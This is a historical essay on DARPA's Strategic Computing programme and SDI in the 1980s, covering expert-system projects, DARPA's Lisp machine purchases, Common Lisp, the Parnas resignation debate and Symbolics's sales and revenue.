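DARPA had promised Congress three products from Strategic Computing: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system for fleet commanders. It planned to use expert systems in all three, to plan the vehicle's route, advise the pilot about threats, and keep track of which ships were ready for a mission. In 1983 few AI researchers had a computer that ran large Lisp programs well, so DARPA paid for both computers and programs. It bought many of the computers centrally, through the Machine Acquisition Program. Its purchases included Symbolics machines, which its researchers later stopped requesting.

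### Tools for building expert systems

Ronald Ohlander, a naval officer with a doctorate in computer science, was managing DARPA's AI research when Strategic Computing began. The program would raise the annual budget for this research from $14 million to $44 million. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA wanted expert systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the target was at least 120 times as fast.

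DARPA hoped to get the extra speed from parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors. Other Strategic Computing contractors were still designing these, and the agency expected prototypes of those meant for AI by 1990. But Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted work on the vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the fleet system to start at once. Researchers therefore needed computers they could buy in 1984, even if much faster machines would replace them within a few years.

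Writing the rules was slow too, because programmers had to question specialists at length and turn their answers into a form the computer could use. MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program from the early 1970s, took twenty person-years and had only 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hoped to shorten the work with a "shell", an expert system with the reasoning machinery but no rules. A programmer could then add rules about aircraft faults or fleet movements to make a working system. Researchers had already made a shell out of MYCIN, and DARPA now wanted one general enough for all its military applications.

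Ohlander advertised for proposals in February 1984 and chose six of the fifty he received. Five were for research on particular problems, such as how a program should reason when its information is uncertain. The sixth, from the company Teknowledge, was for a general shell. Lynn Conway, who was helping to run Strategic Computing, insisted on a second attempt at the shell, so Ohlander added another young company, IntelliCorp. Both companies were in northern California, and Edward Feigenbaum, who had warned Congress about Japan in his book, had helped start them.

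IntelliCorp began in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, selling biologists access to a program that planned gene-cloning experiments. When sales disappointed, it turned one of Feigenbaum's systems into KEE, a shell for Lisp users that went on sale in late 1983. DARPA gave the company $1,286,781 to develop a more powerful successor that was supposed to explain its conclusions, compare several hypothetical situations and plan its own work, among many other things. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them in one program.

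Teknowledge received $1,813,260 over two years for ABE, a system that would let different expert systems and ordinary programs work together. The company already sold a shell named S.1 that ran on VAX and Symbolics computers. A contractor like this could bring Symbolics business both by using the machines itself and by selling software to customers who then needed them.

Neither company produced the general shell. ABE was late and could not combine its parts as promised. IntelliCorp's research leader, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987, and the remaining researchers worked on separate parts of the problem without making them fit together. However, IntelliCorp used some of the work to improve later versions of KEE, and developers used ABE to prototype a planning system for the Pacific Fleet. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in September 1987, told both companies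 to expect no more money for their shells once their current contracts ended.

Teknowledge also had trouble with Lisp itself. General Motors, one of its main investors, insisted on expert systems written in C, which ran on almost any computer. DARPA's second contract did not let Teknowledge spend the agency's money on translating ABE from Lisp into C, so the company had to pay for the conversion some other way. The restriction was odd, since Robert Kahn had written in a May 1983 draft of the Strategic Computing plan that the programme would support C because so many people used it. The episode fits Phillips's argument that government work left AI companies badly prepared for business customers, although Teknowledge evidently knew what General Motors wanted.

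### The Pilot's Associate

The 1983 plan described the pilot's assistant, officially the Pilot's Associate, only vaguely. DARPA paid Perceptronics and other companies to work out what it should do, and they settled on five cooperating expert systems. One would plan the mission, one would monitor the aircraft's equipment for faults, one would assess the situation outside, and one would recommend tactics. The fifth would communicate with the pilot, who could give some commands by voice.

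The Air Force took a strong interest and did most of the planning at its Wright Aeronautical Laboratory in Ohio. One of the laboratory's scientists recalled that the statement of work became "an almost philosophical document", with few detailed requirements, because nobody could specify the system in advance. In February 1986 the government chose two teams. Lockheed led eight companies and universities on a version for air-to-air combat and received $13.2 million. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies on a version for ground attack and received $8.8 million. Both companies agreed to pay half the cost of the work, hoping it would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

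These terms are mixed evidence on whether military buyers were lenient. The contractors had great freedom over what to build, but a company paying half the bill has a reason to care what its computers cost.

The teams used Lisp on both Symbolics and Sun machines, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. This detail is missing from Phillips's account of Inference's work on the project. A Strategic Computing project was therefore using machines from Symbolics's chief competitor alongside those from Symbolics.

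Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computers needed 180 minutes to process the 30-minute simulated flight, so the system ran at one-sixth of the necessary speed. The Air Force was pleased anyway. Lockheed had not used the fastest computers available for much of the software, and the planners were counting on better ones by about 1990.

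For the next demonstration, in November 1989, the team rewrote some of the programs in faster languages, moved some of the expert systems to faster machines, and adapted the system to handle less perfect data from the aircraft's sensors. The project then stalled when it moved towards more realistic combat conditions. The separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers reduced this problem by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do, but they could not get it to recognise certain manoeuvres by other aircraft and predict where all the aircraft would end up. By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not go into service. Carl Lizza and Sheila Banks, who managed the work for the Air Force, wrote that year that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design".

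Even a successful Pilot's Associate might have done little for Symbolics, whose machines were useful for writing the software but far too large for a fighter's cockpit. DARPA had turned to Texas Instruments for a Lisp computer small enough to fly. In December 1983, three months before approving its first bulk purchase from Symbolics, DARPA awarded Texas Instruments $6 million over 27 months to put a Lisp processor on a single chip. Roland and Shiman explain that the complete computer would fit on nine small circuit cards and use much less power than a normal Lisp machine, so the military could build it into aircraft and other equipment. Texas Instruments agreed to spend another $6 million of its own on the software.

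This sum, which went to one of Symbolics's competitors, was more than twice the value of DARPA's first bulk order for Symbolics machines. It supported work on a single-chip processor, and Symbolics did not announce its own until 1987. DARPA wanted good Lisp computers for its projects and had no particular reason to care which company made them.

The Navy's expert systems were more successful than the Pilot's Associate. In June 1986 contractors installed the FRESH program at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where it tracked the readiness of ships and helped staff decide which ones to send. DARPA had set up a test room near the operations centre that received the same data, so naval officers could try each version and ask for changes. By 1987 FRESH could do in 90 minutes what had usually taken the staff fifteen hours. A second system, tested on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*,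 also impressed the Navy, although it could not keep up with events in real time. The expert systems and computers of the mid-1980s were much better suited to fleet planning than to helping pilots, because planners could wait an hour and a half for an answer.

### The first thirty machines

When Strategic Computing began, DARPA's AI researchers complained most about a lack of computing power. Most were still sharing DEC machines, and few could afford a Lisp machine on an ordinary research budget. Ohlander set up the Machine Acquisition Program to buy the machines for them.

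He used the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California as his purchasing agent. ISI already ran a successful DARPA service that let university researchers share the cost of manufacturing experimental chips. In August 1983, before DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing, ISI offered to buy thirty Symbolics 3600s at about 35 per cent below the regular price. It would charge only for the machines and for its staff's time and materials. DARPA gave ISI the contract but did not yet let it buy the computers.

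ISI then looked at the alternatives, and they were poor:

- LMI's computer was a hand-wired prototype running at half its intended speed, with a fast memory that did not work.
- Xerox's Dorado was still unstable, and the company would not lend one for testing.
- Texas Instruments was a long way from having anything to sell.

On 13 March 1984 ISI sent Ohlander a formal case for buying from Symbolics without competitive bids. A week later DARPA approved thirty 3600s for $2,759,325, or about $92,000 each, and said it would look at the competing machines again before buying more.

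Roland and Shiman write that Lisp machines in general sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and Good Science Project describes this as the price before DARPA's discount. Judging by the order, that range is too low for the first 3600s. If DARPA did get 35 per cent off, the regular price was about $141,000. An e-mail from December 1984, cited in Roland and Shiman's notes, gives the discounts from Symbolics as 15 to 30 per cent, which would still imply a regular price of $108,000 to $131,000.

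ISI ran each new machine at its California offices for thirty to sixty days before sending it on. In the first batch it found a serious fault in the display units, which Symbolics corrected before any researcher received one. The machines then went out as "government furnished equipment", which meant that the government had paid for them and still owned them, but the researchers could keep them indefinitely. DARPA seldom asked for a machine back, so the machines usually stayed in the laboratories, losing value, until somebody sold them as surplus or threw them away.

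This arrangement separated the person who chose the computer from the organisation that paid for it. A researcher who asked for a Symbolics machine did not have to give up an assistant's salary to get one, so had less reason to worry about the price. DARPA, however, bargained hard. ISI got software maintenance from Symbolics for $76,176, which was 85 per cent below the list price of $495,000. ISI charged about 2 per cent of the cost of the machines for running the scheme. At least in its central purchases, DARPA was not the careless customer that the MIT students had described in their account of Star Wars money.

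### One Lisp for all the machines

ISI said it chose the 3600 partly because Symbolics could easily adapt its version of Lisp to the common standard that DARPA wanted. Lisp then had several incompatible dialects. Xerox had taken over one popular dialect, Interlisp, and made it proprietary, while laboratories around the country were developing four or five others. A group that received a program from another laboratory might have to rewrite much of it before it would run.

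Robert Englemore, a DARPA manager from 1979 to 1981, had started work on a shared version of Lisp before Strategic Computing existed. He brought together five researchers to agree on one. The group, which included people from Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford and Symbolics, finished a draft of Common Lisp in early 1984. In mid-1984 Ohlander invited companies, universities and government agencies to a meeting in Monterey, California, where they accepted Common Lisp as a standard that anybody could use. DARPA then required every manufacturer to offer it on any machine bought for Strategic Computing. The Information Sciences Institute worked on both the purchases and the language. Its *1985 Annual Technical Report* (1986) lists a "Common LISP framework" among its research projects for DARPA.

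A university group that wrote a planning program in Common Lisp on a Symbolics 3670 could send the source code to another group with a Texas Instruments Explorer, who could compile and run it. The two processors had different instructions, but each manufacturer supplied a compiler for the same language. This was very useful to DARPA, which was paying many groups to work on parts of the same systems and wanted to be able to combine the results.

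The standard did not cover everything that a Symbolics customer used. Manufacturers could still compete by adding their own programming tools to Common Lisp, and Symbolics had some of the best. A program that kept to Common Lisp could move to another machine, but it was much harder to transfer if it relied heavily on the Symbolics system. If the planning program drew its maps with Symbolics's own window functions, for example, the second group would have to rewrite that part for the Explorer.

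Common Lisp therefore helped Symbolics at first and hurt it later. In 1984 it helped the company win DARPA's first order, because the 3600 was the best available machine on which to introduce the standard. Later it made customers easier to lose, because researchers who had written their programs in Common Lisp could move to any computer with a good Common Lisp compiler, even one that was not a Lisp machine. Symbolics had little choice but to take part in the standard, since DARPA would not have bought its machines without Common Lisp, and by helping to write it the company could at least make sure that it suited its own products.

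### DARPA looks for competition

By the second round of purchases, after the Monterey meeting, Symbolics was offering the 3670 and the smaller 3640, and ISI had more than thirty requests for them. Texas Instruments and Xerox now had machines to sell, but they had no track record, so no researcher asked for one. LMI also had machines ready and, according to Roland and Shiman, refused to cut its prices by much. Some makers of general-purpose workstations were also interested but held back because they thought Symbolics had already captured the market.

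Ohlander responded by approving another twenty Symbolics machines for $1,092,000, or $54,600 each. Roland and Shiman call them "3540s", probably a mistake for 3640s, the smaller of the two models on offer. The price per machine was 41 per cent lower than in the first order, though part of the difference must come from buying a smaller model.

He also had ISI write to all eligible researchers in March 1985 to tell them they could have any combination of commercial equipment that met their research needs and belonged to a category DARPA had approved for their project. ISI compared the manufacturers' machines on performance and cost, but vaguely enough to keep DARPA's special discounts confidential. A researcher who worked mainly on graphics could now see that a different combination might suit the project better than a Symbolics machine.

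Roland and Shiman think the letter worked, because some researchers began to choose the Explorer, which was good enough for many purposes and cost less. Their totals for each manufacturer come from an e-mail of 4 December 1985, and the discounts in their notes from the e-mail of a year earlier.

| Manufacturer | Discount negotiated by the end of 1984 | Machines sold to the programme by December 1985 |
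|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 15–30% | 83 |
| Texas Instruments | 40% | 10 |
| Xerox | 30–50% | 5 |
| LMI | 57% | 1 |

Symbolics gave the smallest discounts and sold by far the most machines. The 57 per cent discount for LMI conflicts with Roland and Shiman's statement that the company would not offer a substantial discount, and they do not explain the difference. LMI may have made an offer that it later withdrew. Even with LMI excluded, the pattern suggests that researchers cared more about a machine's quality and reputation than about how much DARPA saved.

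The letter had a moderate effect at best. The first two orders account for 50 of the 83 Symbolics machines. If Symbolics sold the programme no others before March 1985, it then supplied 33 of the remaining 49 machines, or about two-thirds. That is a smaller share than before, when no other manufacturer was getting requests, but Symbolics was still well ahead.

The totals add up to 99 machines, whereas Roland and Shiman say elsewhere that the programme had bought more than 100 Lisp machines by the end of 1985. A few late orders in December could explain the gap. The spending is less certain. Roland and Shiman put it at over $8 million by the end of 1985, but Keith Uncapher, who had founded ISI, told them ten years later that he was not sure the programme had spent $8.5 million. He remembered a reduction to $4 million, which is close to the $3.85 million for the first two orders. The messages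 written at the time are better evidence than his memory. One from March 1986 records $8.4 million spent so far, and a total of $4 million would have left only about $150,000 for all the machines after the first two orders.

The programme was a good customer for Symbolics but not an enormous one, since the company had installed more than 1,500 systems by autumn 1985. DARPA also paid for Lisp machines outside the programme. Laboratories could still buy computers with their own grants, and some of the parallel computers in Strategic Computing needed Lisp machines to operate. One was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis had designed at MIT with tens of thousands of very simple processors. Its user typed a program into an ordinary Lisp machine, which then sent instructions to all the processors at once. DARPA agreed in 1984 to pay $3 million for a prototype. Another MIT group also used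 Strategic Computing money to connect several Lisp machines in a network, which imitated a new type of parallel computer that the group had not yet built.

### The researchers turn to Sun

By early 1986, less than a year after ISI's letter, researchers in the programme were asking for general-purpose workstations. The Machine Acquisition Program bought 23 Suns in February and had ordered 45 in all by June. Roland and Shiman write that by then the programme was buying workstations almost exclusively. The change was rapid, given that the program had taken about 21 months to buy its 99 Lisp machines.

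The new workstations appealed mainly because of their price. Even with DARPA's discounts, a Lisp machine cost three to four times as much, so the programme could give computers to three or four people in a laboratory for the price of one Symbolics machine. Workstations could also run the growing range of software written in other languages.

Roland and Shiman give the "Sun Sparc" as an example of the machines researchers were choosing, and Good Science Project repeats this. It must be a mistake, since Sun did not release its first computers with its SPARC processor until 1987. In early 1986 the researchers were most likely getting the Sun-3, which had a Motorola 68020 processor.

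The mistake matters because a SPARC machine would have been much faster. The Symbolics 3640 was only about 1.3 times as fast as a 68020 at full speed on Moon's Lisp test. Researchers therefore did not need to wait for a workstation faster than a Lisp machine. They gave up some speed, along with the excellent Symbolics debugger and other tools, for a computer at a third or a quarter of the price.

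Common Lisp made the change easier, because a group that had followed DARPA's standard could move much of its work to a Sun, and new students could learn the language on either machine. The programme's buying rules also helped. Ohlander had promised in 1985 to buy whatever suited the research within the approved categories, mainly so that other Lisp machine makers could compete with Symbolics. This also let researchers choose something other than a Lisp machine, which nobody seems to have expected.

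The timing matters to the claim that Symbolics suffered when military money disappeared. DARPA's budget was coming under pressure in the same months, which may have made a cheaper computer more appealing. But the Machine Acquisition Program still had money to spend in the first half of 1986, and it spent nearly all of it on Suns. The program's recipients were among the customers best suited to a Symbolics machine. They wrote large experimental programs in Lisp and did not pay for their own computers, and most of them had asked for Symbolics when DARPA gave them a choice in 1984 and 1985.

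The programme shrank during the 1987 and 1988 financial years as the budget cuts took effect, but it did not stop completely. The Information Sciences Institute's *1987 Annual Technical Report*, which covers July 1986 to November 1987, still lists buying computers for Strategic Computing among the institute's projects. Between 1984 and 1992 the programme spent more than $15 million on equipment of all kinds, over half of it by March 1986. When purchases picked up again in 1989, most of the money went on parallel computers that Strategic Computing had helped to develop.

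## What the Strategic Defense Initiative paid for

SDI cost $30.4 billion from 1985 to 1993, about thirty times the roughly $1 billion that DARPA spent on Strategic Computing over ten years. SDI spent most of its money on sensors and weapons. Spending even a small share on expert systems could have made it a big customer for a company like Symbolics, but Symbolics' sales fell while SDI's budget was still growing.

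### Old research under a new name

*Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, traces American work on missile defence back to the German V-2 attacks of the Second World War. In 1958 the Secretary of Defense gave the most advanced part of this work to the agency that became DARPA, which later studied lasers and particle beams as weapons. The Pentagon deployed one system, Safeguard, and then closed it because it cost too much, but the research continued.

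SDI began mainly by collecting this research from across the government. Roland and Shiman report that the existing projects came to $1.6 billion, and that the administration added $400 million to reach $2 billion, a total it thought grand enough for Reagan's announcement. Robert Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, had doubts about the missile shield and feared it would take money from better programmes. They cooperated in transferring projects to SDI anyway, which let Cooper clear unwanted ones out of DARPA.

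The $2 billion was probably the amount requested rather than the amount received. For 1985 the president asked for $1.8 billion for the Pentagon's share of SDI, and Congress appropriated $1.4 billion. The Department of Energy also did SDI research, at an average of nearly $200 million a year. If it received about that much in 1985, the total request was about $2 billion and the total funding about $1.6 billion, so Congress cut roughly the amount that was meant to be new money.

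GAO warns against comparing missile defence budgets from before and after SDI, because the programme took over some projects that had not previously counted as missile defence. A laboratory could therefore become part of Star Wars without starting new work or receiving more money. If it already had a Symbolics machine, someone could later have reasonably described that machine as belonging to a Star Wars project.

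### The budget and the dates

The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists the Pentagon's requests and appropriations for SDI. The agency succeeded SDIO, the office that ran the programme. The US government's financial year begins in October, so 1985 here means October 1984 to September 1985.

| Financial year | President's request ($ billion) | Appropriation ($ billion) |
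|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The MIT students who made the Star Wars argument thought that SDI had given Symbolics an easy market before the company went public in November 1984. According to a Department of Defense report to Congress, the law authorising SDI's 1985 budget is dated 19 October 1984. SDIO therefore had its first full budget for only a few weeks before the share offering, which was hardly enough time to award contracts, let alone for contractors to order and receive computers. Older missile defence projects could have bought Symbolics machines before then, but those purchases would not have resulted from Reagan's programme.

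The students also connected the fall in sales with the end of Star Wars, which they dated to 1988 or earlier. The appropriations rule this out. Symbolics's revenue fell in each of the three years after 1986, while SDI's appropriation rose by about a third over the same period, well ahead of inflation. SDI's funding was first cut in 1991, by more than a quarter, when Symbolics had already shrunk to a small fraction of its former size. The following year, funding rose to slightly above its level before the cut, and the Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, did not announce "the end of the Star Wars era" until May 1993.

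Contractors may still have felt disappointed in the late 1980s, because the administration kept requesting far more than Congress appropriated. Robert Hale (1987) of the Congressional Budget Office told a House committee in March of that year that the request for the next five years came to about $37 billion. Congress appropriated $18.3 billion for those years. A company that had planned around the requests would have had to cancel some purchases, even though its budget might have been growing.

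However, GAO found that nearly half of the gap between request and appropriation in 1987 fell on directed energy weapons, such as lasers. Battle management, the part of SDI most likely to use AI, did not bear the largest share. These rising totals could hide a cut to AI alone, but SDI spending did not collapse in a way that could explain what happened to Symbolics.

### Critics who saw one programme

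People already confused SDI with Strategic Computing in the 1980s, partly because of Cooper. The critics in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility first met through an electronic discussion group at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in 1981. They incorporated their organisation in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced SDI. They mainly feared that the government would let unreliable computers make decisions about nuclear war.

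Cooper, who privately doubted SDI, made this fear worse when he defended it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether a president would have time to approve firing on missiles that had just been launched. Cooper called the question hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that he did not want the programme in the hands of "a man like you". According to Roland and Shiman, the computer professionals decided that they didn't want Cooper in charge of Strategic Computing either.

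The critics also linked the two programmes through AI. In June 1983 Cooper had told Congress that existing supercomputers were built for numerical calculation, while Strategic Computing would develop machines for symbolic processing, the kind of work Lisp was designed for. He presented this as the programme's great attraction. Severo Ornstein and Terry Winograd, two leading members of the group, saw it as a good reason to oppose the programme, because they thought AI was too unpredictable to be anywhere near nuclear weapons.

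SDIO hoped to benefit from DARPA's work, though critics were wrong to think that Strategic Computing hid SDI's costs. In December 1985 a panel advising SDIO named Strategic Computing among the programmes that were making computers faster and smaller. It recommended using the results of such research instead of paying for the same work twice. The students claimed nearly the opposite, that Star Wars led DARPA to fund expert systems.

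### What the software had to do

That panel, the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 to work out how computers could manage a battle against incoming missiles. Its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), explains why the problem was so hard.

A long-range missile fires its engines for only a few minutes after launch. During this time it is large, fragile and easy to see from space. It then releases a carrier that sends about ten warheads on slightly different paths, and a future Soviet missile would probably release decoys as well. Warheads and decoys then coast through space together for 20 to 30 minutes. They separate in the atmosphere because the decoys are lighter, but by then the defence may have only 40 seconds left to shoot.

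It was therefore best to hit missiles early, which required weapons in orbit. The panel assumed that each orbiting platform could reach targets up to 2,000 kilometres away, and so covered about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If every Soviet missile took off from one place, only about 2.5 per cent of the platforms would be close enough to fire while the missiles' engines were burning. Within minutes, the defence had to assign targets to these few platforms, check the results, and pass the surviving missiles to its next layer. By then many platforms would have moved, and the attacker might have destroyed others.

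People could not make thousands of such decisions in time, so software would have to make them. In June 1985 an Air Force electronics commander said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* that SDI pushed battle management to its limits, and listed AI among the technologies involved. Expert systems seemed a natural choice because the work looked so much like a commander's judgement.

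### Parnas resigns from the panel

David Parnas resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software that SDI needed. He was not opposed to military work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

Parnas began with a general difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold eleven, because a small change in load produces a small change in strain. But a tiny change in input can send a program down an untested path, and a large program has too many paths to test them all. Programmers therefore find many errors only after people have started using the program.

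Missile defence made each of the usual remedies harder to apply:

- Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change both on the day of the attack.
- Nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and computers would still be working, or how much computing the battle would require.
- The system could never have a realistic test before the war in which it was needed.
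- The war would be over before anybody could correct a mistake. The armed forces often relied on such corrections, and Parnas recalled programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter to repair software.

He thought better programming methods would help, but not enough. He had worked on a Navy project to rewrite an existing program using the best methods that academics could recommend. They had expected it to take two to four years, but it was still going on. He was equally doubtful about mathematical proofs that a program is correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof can only show that a program matches its specification. Nobody knew enough to write a specification for SDI that they could trust.

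Parnas devoted one essay to AI, in which he distinguished between two kinds of work that went by that name. The first was any program that solved a problem that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen excellent work of this kind, but each program used methods specific to its own problem, so there was no general technique that SDI could use. The second was programming with rules of thumb taken from human specialists, as expert systems do. He thought this approach was dangerous because the rules people give are often incomplete or inconsistent, and programmers deal with failures by adding more rules until nobody can predict what the program will do.

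He complained that discussions of expert systems always cited the same success, a program that configured DEC's VAX computers, and said he had read that even this program was now a nightmare to maintain. This criticism was soon out of date, because within a year the Navy was using another expert system, FRESH. However, fleet planners had time to check its answers, which the operators of a missile defence would not have.

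Parnas's best argument against expert systems was that they need an expert. A programmer can ask an experienced fraud investigator how to recognise a stolen charge card. For missile defence, the programmer would need someone who could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, and Parnas doubted that such a person existed. A faster Lisp machine or a better programming tool would not have solved this problem, because without an expert there were no rules to program.

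Parnas's resignation became national news, and he told The New York Times (1985) that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". Four prominent computer scientists debated the subject at MIT that year, and Jacky attended.

### The panel replies

The rest of the panel finished its report in December. Its members included Danny Cohen of the Information Sciences Institute, which was also buying Lisp machines for DARPA. They concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years, but called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem".

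They agreed with Parnas that such a large program would always contain errors, that nobody could test the whole system in advance, and that no breakthrough in programming was likely. They also agreed with him about AI, listing expert systems among several technologies they did not expect to be "sufficient in themselves". They proposed changing the missile defence system so that it needed simpler software.

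The Eastport Study Group blamed the contractors for much of the difficulty. Several companies had chosen the sensors and weapons first and left the software until later, treating it as less than 5 per cent of the cost. Their designs depended on close coordination across the whole system. The panel calculated that in some cases, such as preventing two platforms from shooting at the same target, this coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent. It recommended giving up most of that improvement and having satellites work in small, changing groups that made most of their own decisions, while a central command kept overall control.

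This would also make testing easier. The United States had never fired all its nuclear missiles at once, but it was reasonably confident in them because one missile's failure does not usually cause another to fail. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can estimate how many of a thousand would. The panel wanted to estimate the performance of the whole defence in the same way, by testing a few groups of satellites.

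The comparison works only if the groups fail independently. Groups running the same program could all make the same mistake at once, for example by taking a new Soviet decoy for a warhead. The panel proposed having different teams write different versions of the software. It admitted that programmers working separately might still make similar errors, and it recommended research on how often this happened. Parnas could also have replied that none of the teams would know what the decoys looked like.

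I think Parnas had the stronger case about confidence in a complete defence, and the panel had better advice on designing a partial one. SDI later moved towards independent units when it adopted Brilliant Pebbles in 1990. The plan called for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors and enough computing power to operate alone if necessary. GAO attributes the change mainly to concerns about cost and the vulnerability of larger satellites to attack. The United States never deployed Brilliant Pebbles, so the disagreement over the software remained untested.

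### How much of it was AI?

GAO divides SDI's spending from 1985 to 1993 by purpose:

| Purpose | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Sensors | 7.9 |
| Interceptors that destroy a target by hitting it | 7.4 |
| Directed energy weapons | 5.2 |
| Systems analysis and battle management | 5.0 |
| Survivability and other technologies | 2.9 |
| Department of Energy research | 1.7 |
| Construction and headquarters | 0.3 |

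The SDI budget has no separate line for AI. Most AI work probably came under systems analysis and battle management, but that money also paid for design studies, engineering support, communications experiments and a national centre for simulating missile attacks. Some AI work could equally have been part of the sensor budget. The Department of Defense explained that the armed services and other defence agencies also carried out the programme, so SDIO did not do all the spending itself, and an SDI project's computers might appear only in an Air Force contractor's records.

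*Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative's Battle Management/Command* collected opinions on which AI techniques would be most useful. Expert systems and automatic programming were among the favourites, for tasks such as identifying targets and allocating sensors. The study warned against treating these opinions as facts, and they are not evidence of what SDI bought.

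A survey that Harvey Fiala wrote in 1988 came closer to describing actual projects. Fiala was a software engineer at Rockwell International, which was developing an interceptor for SDI. He estimated that an early missile defence system would need 3 million lines of software for fighting the battle and 5 million for development, testing and training. He thought AI could provide 10 per cent of the battle software and 45 per cent of the rest, a total of 2.55 million lines, or 32 per cent of all the software.

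Fiala based this estimate of what AI could do on his beliefs about its general abilities, and he was openly arguing for more AI. He thought Parnas had been mistaken on several points and that three years of progress had strengthened the case for AI. But even he expected AI to be much more useful for supporting the programmers than for running the battle.

Fiala's examples are more revealing than his percentages. He described more than thirty expert systems for space work, most of them for the space shuttle, satellites and the planned space station. He named only one that was in use for SDI, Rockwell's ADAES, which helped engineers sort through the huge amount of data from their simulations. Fiala was an engineer on an SDI project and wanted to promote AI, so he had every reason to mention other successes if he knew of them. He did not say what computer ADAES ran on, and he mentioned Lisp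 machines only once, in a list of AI processors that he expected to become faster during the ten years or more before a complete missile defence could be ready.

He also warned that cancelling SDI would be "a serious blow to AI technology", because the programme could give AI the boost it needed to mature. In 1988, an engineer working on SDI thus still described its great benefits for AI as yet to come, although the students thought the programme had ended by then.

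The Eastport Study Group, which advised SDI, recommended research on "exploratory programming", in which programmers with fast computers and good tools can tear a program apart and rebuild it. This suited Symbolics very well, as the company's David Moon described its typical user in almost exactly these terms. The panel did not name any make of computer, though, and it complained that the Pentagon's purchasing rules discouraged defence contractors from investing in equipment. Some commercial chip designers had much better computers than people doing similar work for the government. It would probably have been hard to sell a $100,000 workstation to contractors in that position.

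Parnas partly supports the students' view that military officials were undemanding. Several people had told him that SDI's software was impossible but that the project should continue because it would pay for good research. He answered that the Pentagon was bad at choosing research because the officials in charge did not understand what they were buying. He said he had watched millions of dollars being wasted on a computer design that the Navy abandoned only many years after its faults had become clear. But his examples came from his earlier work for the Pentagon, and he did not accuse SDIO of buying unnecessary Lisp machines.

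Without a figure for AI spending, the share of Symbolics's sales that came from SDI cannot be calculated, but the budget sets rough limits. Symbolics had installed more than 1,500 systems by autumn 1985, when SDI had received one year of funding. If battle management received the same share of the Pentagon's SDI budget that year as it did over the whole period, it had about $240 million. Buying 500 of those systems at $100,000 each would have used a fifth of that money, which is very unlikely given battle management's many other expenses.

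Later purchases could have been larger. On the same assumption, battle management received about $2.3 billion from 1986 to 1989, and 1 per cent of that would have bought 230 machines at the same price. Most of those sales would have come after 1986 and would have slowed Symbolics's decline.

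## Symbolics's accounts and its forgiving market

SDI could have bought only a small share of the 1,500 computers Symbolics had installed by autumn 1985, so other customers must have paid for most of the company's growth. In fiscal 1986, its best year, Symbolics took in $114.2 million. Its customers included universities, defence contractors, car makers and software companies. For several years they put up with high prices, late deliveries and, at least once, computers that did not work.

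### Revenue and profit

Symbolics's fiscal year ended around the end of June, so fiscal 1986 began in summer 1985. Graylin and colleagues give its revenue from products and services for fiscal 1986 to 1988. Symbolics gave its total revenue for fiscal 1985 in a May 1986 press kit. The trade and local press reported many of its later profits and losses.

| Fiscal year | Products ($ million) | Services ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Profit or loss |
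|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | – | – | 69 | – |
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 | Profit of $1.4 million or $3.1 million in the second quarter (reports differ) |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 | Loss of more than $25 million |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 | Loss of $19.9 million in the first half |
| 1989 | – | – | 16.3 in the first quarter | Profit of $0.4 million in the first quarter |

The students and Phillips give only charts, without figures, for the years before fiscal 1985. Symbolics shipped its first computer in September 1981 and depended heavily on investors at the start. Phillips lists $250,000 from friends and family, $1.5 million from venture capitalists and, in early 1982, $500,000 from the electronics company General Instruments. By the beginning of 1984, Symbolics had 300 employees.

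Symbolics's computers were still easy to sell in 1985. Revenue rose by about two-thirds in fiscal 1986, the first full fiscal year after the public offering of November 1984, although the students thought the market had been forgiving mainly before the offering.

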